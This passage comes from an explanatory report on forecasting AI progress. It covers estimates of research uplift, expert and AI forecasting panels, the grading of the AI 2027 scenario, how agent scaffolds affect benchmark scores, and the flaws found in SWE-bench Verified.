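Cotra finds the polls more believable. Doubling overall progress would have required an uplift of roughly 4 to 9 at first, and maybe 10 by now, because ideas have become harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that even an uplift of 7 has absurd consequences, calculating that Anthropic would then rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its frontier models. Cotra accepts something close to this, and argues that making everyone think and work ten times faster is worth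 more to Anthropic than hiring any number of people would have been.

OpenAI asked its researchers a version of Tadepalli's question, about what they would give up to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli converts that into an uplift of about 1.3 and a rate of progress of only 1.10 to 1.12. These figures underestimate the total uplift from AI, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, but the answers are still hard to reconcile with an uplift of 10.

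### Computing power and judgement

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out compute for experiments. When researchers become more productive, a sensible company gives them more chips to test ideas on. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model to estimate that doubling the usual experimental compute would raise overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI. In the equation above, this extra compute would reduce the uplift needed for a doubling from about 6 to 3.4.

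A modeller can answer that moving the chips is part of the loop, since the agents made it worthwhile. That answer still credits the speed-up to AI, but it weakens the forecast, because a company can move chips to experiments only until no more can be spared from other uses. This part of the speed-up therefore can't keep compounding.

Davidson thinks experience so far has refuted the strictest view of bottlenecks, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing power. If METR is right, more labour has already roughly doubled the rate of progress. Kwa's figures are evidence against an equally strict bottleneck within a researcher's own job. If coding had taken half of researchers' time, and code were useful only in fixed proportion to their other work, they would have had no reason to write more than twice as much code, however fast coding became. They wrote eight times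 as much, though some of it may have had little value.

Neither argument covers a bottleneck that starts to slow progress only later, which Davidson considers the most plausible kind. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

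Agents could fail to take over the part of research that requires judgement, such as choosing what to work on. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If choosing what to work on makes up a fifth of research and people keep doing it, the uplift can never exceed 5. With experimental compute on its usual trend, the speed-up in progress can then never exceed 1.9. A speed-up of 1.7 would be close to that maximum, and 2027 would bring fast but roughly steady progress.

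METR measured progress on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so the estimate also doesn't cover work that needs human judgement. Tadepalli argues that even fully automated AI research might not quickly produce AI that beats experts in other fields, because companies would still have to collect data from those fields. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, but METR's report contains no evidence on that further step. The report therefore doesn't justify simply doubling the old rate of progress to forecast what agents will do in law or nursing next year.

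### If only one company has speeded up

If a company doubled its rate of progress while its rivals kept to the old rate, it would go from level with them to a year ahead in twelve months. No gap of that size has appeared in public. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra shared the lead on Epoch's index in November, and Google DeepMind, which Tadepalli had thought was out of the race, caught up in the autumn. Tadepalli takes DeepMind's return as evidence that help from internal models doesn't yet decide who leads. Tadepalli also says DeepMind's research automation results look more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic.

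The modellers could reply that other companies may have sped up too, as OpenAI's figures on delegated research tasks suggest. They could also reply that Anthropic's lead may be in models it hasn't released. Tadepalli concedes that the gap between internal models may not have closed.

If every leading company has sped up, the agents on sale in late 2027 should be well above the old trend, and several firms will be selling them. If only Anthropic has, most buyers will see ordinary progress while Anthropic works with agents up to a year ahead of the market. An agency that relies on public benchmarks will learn about those agents only when Anthropic releases them.

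## Expert panels, AI forecasters and the record so far

All the methods so far depend on judgement, whether to weight several trend lines or to set the parameters of a simulation. Another approach is to ask many people for their forecasts directly. A survey can cover things that have no long trend to extend, such as public opinion or a breakthrough in mathematics, and it leaves a dated record that anyone can check later.

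### Asking the question

A survey question needs one clear answer by a known date. "What is the longest 80% time horizon that METR will have published by 31 December 2026?" meets this standard if METR keeps publishing horizons, whereas "Will agents be much better next year?" is too vague. The question's writer should therefore also say how it will be resolved if the source stops publishing or changes its tests.

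Even a precise question can cause confusion. An early version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post for an expert panel, misreported a question about future AI scenarios. Panellists had predicted how the panel would later judge each scenario, not how likely the scenario was. Someone sure that a scenario won't happen may still expect a fifth of the panel to say it did. The institute corrected the post after readers objected.

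Each person gives a probability for a yes-or-no question, and usually a median and a range for a quantity. The organiser then pools the answers, most often by taking the median across people, because a few extreme answers barely affect it. If five people forecast 2, 3, 3.5, 5 and 100 hours, the median is 3.5 hours and the average is about 23.

Pooling forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel out, though it can't remove errors that everyone shares. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually on world events) took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers and finds that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. The pooled forecasts still didn't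 beat a simple rule that continued the current trend.

### Scoring the answers

The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, write as

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given for event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

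The Democrat Josh Turek won Iowa's Senate race in November 2026. Superforecasters at the company Good Judgment had given Turek a 52% chance, and the betting market Polymarket had given 43%:

- Superforecasters: (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23
- Polymarket: (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32

A single race is weak evidence. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters' average score over 16 races was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101. These averages assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished.

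Forecasters get their lowest (best) expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. If someone thinks an event has a 70% chance and says so, their expected score is 0.21. Saying 100% to sound decisive raises it to 0.30, and saying 50% to be safe raises it to 0.25.

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. To check this, Wang and colleagues sort forecasts into ten bands and compare the average forecast in each band with the share of those events that happened. If a forecaster gives 80% ranges, about 80% of them should contain the true value.

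Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated but can't tell anyone when to take an umbrella. But a ministry that weighs the cost of a safeguard against the probability of harm needs calibrated probabilities, because an overconfident forecast will make it spend too much or too little.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowd forecasts were generally well calibrated, meaning events happened about as often as predicted, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

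### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest regular survey of this kind on AI. The panel, known as LEAP, surveys 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians for METR's 80% time horizon:

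| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

When the survey opened, the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. Measured in doublings, it was also almost 90% of the growth that the experts expected by then.

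The experts' median implies that the horizon would double about every 7 months from the start of the survey, matching METR's original trend for 2019 to 2025. At the faster rate of doubling every 4 months, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. If success rates fall with task length as they do for GPT-5, an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 19 hours. Cotra's median forecast in January was 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra expected more than 100 hours.

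The experts' two medians are also hard to reconcile. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, or less than nine months on the original trend, but the medians put the two at least three years apart. Medians for separate questions can come from different people, so perhaps no individual held both views. Together, though, the medians imply a sharp slowdown after 2026, and METR's data at the time showed no sign of one.

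METR has since moved to its new task suite, which makes the year-end forecast harder to score. If the best public models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and their success rate falls with task length the way GPT-5's does, their 80% horizon is around 7 hours, twice what the panel expected.

The panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later than the forecasters at the AI Futures Project do. The survey defined AGI as a product that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if that happened, a 25% chance that it would be by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. After METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance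 of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their forecast used a different definition and came six months later, but neither difference explains a gap of more than a decade.

The panel is slowly moving towards shorter timelines. In the first wave, in summer 2025, and again in the eighth, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

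### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now produce forecasts too. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes a typical one as a leading model in a scaffold that guides it through a long research process. The startup Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. A team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars to answer one question, while an AI system is cheap enough to use on hundreds of questions.

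The forecasting website Metaculus compares such systems with people. In the tournaments described in Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), developers enter bots for prize money and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better:

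| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far from statistically significant. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal. For the spring, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest advantage for either team. The best individual forecasters are still people, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer.

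The summer results also show a limit to pooling. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten, because the weaker bots made the pooled forecast less accurate.

Results on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, are similar. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

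LEAP also asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the median answers, published in February, were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. AI systems matched the score within five months, so all three dates now look late, although the question was about beating it.

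Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake, disputes what the result means. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally discuss questions with each other and update their forecasts, and teams outperform individuals. The institute acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

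Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Wang and colleagues tested newer agents with prediction-market sites blocked, on questions about what would happen after 1 July 2026. On 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the leading agents were about as accurate as the market, so the best systems can do more than copy. But over all 287 questions, even the best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than the error from always answering 50%. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than an answer of 50% would have.

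### What nobody has shown that AI forecasters can do

Most of these tests use plain questions about whether something will happen. Governments more often need conditional forecasts, such as how many serious incidents there will be with and without a licence requirement for agents. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them. Experts told Alexander that AI systems are probably still worse at them than top superforecasters, and the institute is preparing a new test.

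Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a policy would do. Suppose governments tend to introduce licences after a series of accidents. A forecaster could then correctly predict more accidents in countries with licences, even if licences prevent accidents. To isolate the effect, the forecaster has to compare cases that differ only in the policy, but no one can observe both outcomes in the real world. The institute's researchers plan to use *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

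Forecasters also have trouble predicting AI progress itself. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

A ministry could therefore use an AI forecaster as a cheap extra opinion on a clear question with a date. Its accuracy on ordinary questions isn't enough reason to rely on it for choosing between policies.

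### What forecasters got right and wrong

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts made since early 2025 with what happened. Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, concludes that the public and superforecasters underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

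Todd's forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists had predicted lower scores than Todd.

The website AI Digest got more accurate forecasts from the 421 people it surveyed around the start of 2025. Many of them were early in AI careers and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close to the actual results. The table combines some of their forecasts with others from LEAP, Todd's comparison, the 2022 tournament and *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025.

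| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| SWE-Bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
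| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |
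| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | Superforecasters in 2022 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | AI researchers in December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |

Some of the forecast errors are smaller than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a coding test, soon after the experts had predicted 14% for 2026. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems. Each problem is therefore worth almost seven points, and the experts had predicted about two correct solutions where GPT-5.2 produced five. Todd gives an even higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, so the forecast was still clearly too low.

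The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast also involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were far too low, and those made afterwards were somewhat too high.

The revenue error had two causes. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, so with the right starting figure they would have predicted at most about $19 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

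All three forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified in 2025 were too high, including the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues had predicted for January 2026. Some survey respondents had expected rapid improvement because AI companies train their models for this benchmark. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. These forecasters therefore weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general.

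### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might advance until it far surpasses people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculate how fast reality has moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion about two months later, but OpenAI took about six months, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

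Across all the quantitative predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. AI's effect on the speed of AI research was behind, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start. In July 2026 they added a note that the overall pace was more like 75%.

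The AI Futures Project published the fuller regrading in August, which gave 70% to 90% depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Part of the rise from 65% comes from leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one for SWE-Bench Verified that had been much too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% in February by averaging by category, but averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%.

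The forecasters estimate when an event will happen by dividing the time the scenario allows for it by the pace. An event 24 months into the scenario would take 37 months at a pace of 65% and 32 months at 75%. Using this method, the AI Futures Project expected coding to be fully automated in mid-2027. The calculation assumes a constant pace, although AI research accelerates in the scenario.

Some of the scenario's predictions can't be scored in terms of pace. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. The scenario's gap between Chinese and American models was about right, at six months compared with an estimated seven. Its largest numerical error was in how much the public would worry about AI.

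The forecasters graded their own scenario, though they publish the individual results in a spreadsheet. Todd notes that the scenario showed the course of events its creators thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected a pace somewhat below 1.

In August, one group estimated that AI's effect on the speed of research was still well behind the scenario. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the same group estimated that it was five months ahead. Both estimates could be quite inaccurate because research speed-up is hard to measure.

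### Why so many forecasts missed in the same direction

Todd identifies two mistakes that made the early forecasts underestimate the pace of progress. The first was to predict progress halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. This seemed reasonable in early 2025, when it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last.

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether time horizons will double every 7 months or every 4, and chooses 5.5. Over a year, the horizon grows 3.3-fold on the slow trend, 8-fold on the fast one and 4.5-fold if it doubles every 5.5 months. If the fast trend continues, the forecast is 43% too low, and if the slow one returns, it is 38% too high. The compromise is a sensible central estimate only if the forecaster also gives a range wide enough to include both trends. Taking the median of hundreds of forecasts doesn't fix this problem if the forecasters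 all make the same compromise.

The second mistake was to read percentage scores on a linear scale. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, it is natural to expect another 2 points in the next period. Todd argues that at steady progress, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. The logistic curve that links ability to test scores gives nearly the same result. For a benchmark whose best score has just risen from 2% to 4% in six months, the two ways of extending the trend give:

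| Method | After 1 more year | After 2 more years | After 3 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 points every six months | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| Take equal steps along the logistic curve | 15% | 42% | 75% |

The same mistake makes forecasts too high near the top of the scale, where the logistic curve flattens and each further point takes more progress than the last. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified was about 72% when OpenAI announced o3, or odds of 2.5 to 1 that the best model would solve a given problem. The survey's forecast was 88%, or odds of 7.3 to 1, and the actual score was 81%, or 4.2 to 1. A forecaster can avoid both errors by converting scores to log odds, extending the trend, and converting back.

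In mathematics, Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. This was partly why Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. FrontierMath scores could not have shown how large that gap was, however they were plotted.

### How many tests the record contains

A long list of low forecasts is weaker evidence of forecaster bias than it looks, because most of the benchmarks depend on the same underlying pace of AI progress. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are closely correlated with scores on the three other benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, perhaps because all five reflect one general ability. If that ability grows unusually fast in one year, forecasts for all five will tend to be too low.

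A standard formula estimates how many independent tests a set of related ones is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, ρ is the average correlation between the forecast errors, and n_eff is the equivalent number of independent questions. If ρ is 0.5, ten questions are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones and a hundred to just under 2, so adding more benchmarks from the same year soon stops helping.

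This also affects calibration checks. If a single pace of progress determined twenty outcomes, perfectly calibrated forecasts would look disastrous in one year out of five, because all twenty outcomes would land above the forecasts' 80th percentiles.

In the AI Digest survey, about 77% of the 80% ranges people gave contained the true value, averaged over all seven questions. That is close to the 80% expected from good calibration, but it is limited evidence because the hundreds of ranges cover only seven outcomes, and five of those are benchmarks that tend to move together. The share also varied by question, at 87% for SWE-Bench Verified and only 58% for revenue.

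Questions on subjects such as revenue, public opinion or China's industrial policy add more information than another coding test would, and so do forecasts from different years. Superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in the 2022 tournament and again on LEAP, which is better evidence of a bias than a dozen underestimates from 2025 alone. Even so, the faster trend since 2024 contributed to many of the errors in both.

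Forecasters also learn from their errors, so a past bias may not last. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since. But a forecaster can overcorrect, as Cotra seems to have done in March 2026.

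## Why the move to agent products makes forecasting harder

Someone who bought access to a chat model in 2023 got roughly what the benchmarks had tested, a model that answered questions. AI companies now also sell agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each combines a model with a scaffold, tools, permissions that limit what the agent may do, and a budget. The companies train their models for this kind of work, and they can change one part of the product without changing the rest.

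A forecaster of agent products therefore has more things to predict than a forecaster of chat models had, and can see fewer of them.

### One model, several scores

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The agent gets a paper's code and data, sets up the software, runs it and answers questions about the results. In November 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs many models in the same scaffolds, reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. About a week later the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that the model did far better in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the team checked and got 78%, then 95% after correcting some grading errors.

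The gap between HAL's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and Claude Code was different for each model:

| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42% | 78% |

The newer Opus model scored 9 points lower than the older one in CORE-Agent but 36 points higher in Claude Code. A forecaster extrapolating from these scores could have predicted either a decline or an improvement, depending on which of the two they used.

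The cost of the runs doesn't explain the difference. HAL's results pages, *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, list the Opus 4.5 run at $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent. A run in a third, general-purpose scaffold cost $127 and scored 33%.

The HAL team isn't sure what caused the jump. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Either way, the effect depends on which model is paired with which scaffold, so a forecaster can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

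Two products from the same company can differ as much. MBABench 2.0 has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial model in a spreadsheet. On the leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, OpenAI's Astra completes 16 tasks (15.8%) in Codex and 8 (7.9%) in ChatGPT.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent tests on SWE-bench Verified in which changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Researchers often report smaller gains, of 2 to 4 points, as advances in the model.

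Some of the reported spread in scores is due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, so each task is worth almost 7 points. GPT-4o's score ranges from 40% to 67% depending on the scaffold. But when the experimenters repeated one run of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed, its score went from 73% to 87%, a change half as large as the biggest scaffold effect.

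### How far a ranking can be trusted

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects statistically, using about 31,000 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. It measures reliability on a scale from 0, where a ranking is pure noise, to 1, where the ranking would hold up under new test conditions of the same kind. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

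For models, the formula is

R = M / (M + S/a + T/n + E/(a·n))

- M is the variance in ability between models, which is what the test should detect.
- S measures how much models differ in which scaffolds suit them.
- T measures how much they differ in which tasks suit them.
- E is the remaining, unexplained variance.
- a is the number of scaffolds and n the number of tasks.

Suppose M and S are both 1, T is 2 and E is 3.3. With 2 scaffolds and 50 tasks, R is 0.64. Adding unlimited tasks raises R only to 0.67, because S/a stays at 0.5. Using 6 scaffolds with the same 50 tasks raises R to 0.82. In the real data, Hardy and colleagues found that unlimited extra tasks would add at most about 0.10.

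A hospital choosing between two finished products can therefore rely on a good benchmark to rank them on the kind of task it tests. The same benchmark gives a forecaster weaker evidence of how fast models are improving, unless the testers used several scaffolds.

METR found a much smaller effect from scaffolds than HAL did. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two products with METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. METR resampled its data many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

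The same model gained 36 points from Claude Code on CORE-Bench and nothing measurable on METR's tasks. METR chooses a scaffold to suit each model, while HAL deliberately used one scaffold for all of them, which may explain much of the difference. Claude Code and Codex are also built for people who check in during the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. A model can score far below its ability with a poor scaffold, but METR's result suggests that a simple, well-chosen one is enough to show most of what the model can do, at least on software tasks. Forecasters should worry most about benchmark series that kept the same scaffold as the models changed.

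### What a larger budget buys

A score also depends on inference compute, the computing power spent on running a model. On a Snorkel AI leaderboard of coding agents, GPT-6 Astra in Codex fully solved 16.3% of 196 stages of work at its highest effort setting, at a cost of $3.87 a stage. At medium effort it solved 14.8%, at $1.33 a stage. That is three more stages for nearly three times the price, and the larger budget may not explain even that gain, because the two runs used slightly different versions of Codex. Similarly, Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code barely changed when METR gave it four times as many tokens.

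These results come from one agent working on a task of moderate size, so they don't show that a forecaster can ignore budgets. Some users spend far more. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers are running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Companies can also now put thousands of agents on one problem. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years for a single agent running nonstop.

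Ordinary tests can miss what a large team of agents can do. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance of solving a problem. It would almost certainly fail all six of METR's standard runs, and the problem would count as out of reach. But if 10,000 agents each try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 86%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Repeated runs of one agent on one task mostly all succeed or all fail, so 10,000 copies may get stuck at the same place. A team can also do better than the formula implies if its members build on each other's partial results. METR has published a curve for task length, but nobody has published one that relates the size of a team to what it can solve. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run agents is growing several-fold a year, so more organisations will be able to run large teams. A forecast based on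 single-agent tests won't cover what those teams can do.

A team of this kind also needs a way to recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line. Most work has no such check, which limits what companies can do with agents and how they can train them.

### Training on work that a program can mark

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can score thousands of attempts at a coding task by running tests, but judging the choice of a new research direction may take a year, and experts may still disagree about it. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives this as the reason that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply elsewhere.

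METR's November 2026 tests, which showed rapid progress on software, also included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, but its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The models are improving at designing evaluations too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", and models from a year ago as "clearly below the bar". But a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

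Small differences in growth rate soon matter when a trend from one field is used to forecast another. Suppose that agents can do one-hour tasks in both software and law, and that the length of task they can do doubles every 4 months in software and every 8 in law. A year later, they can do 8-hour tasks in software and 2.8-hour tasks in law. A forecast for law based on the software trend would be nearly three times too high after one year and eight times too high after two.

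Whether answers can be checked explains only part of the unevenness. OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks that involve writing the code that runs finished models, even though a computer can test that code's speed and correctness. These tasks may depend on knowledge of one company's systems, or on many small decisions that interact. A trend in one kind of programming is therefore only moderate evidence about another kind, even inside the same company.

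A single measure of general ability accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores, so rapid progress in software should raise a forecast for law somewhat. But most of those benchmarks have answers that can be marked, so the correlation among them may overstate how much progress carries over to work that can't be marked.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 with 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its change satisfies hidden tests from the original human repair. Companies soon reported their scores with nearly every major release, so forecasters used the benchmark too.

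The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in about six months. To find out whether agents or the test had reached a limit, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

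The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question a model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one problem, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had added that parameter.

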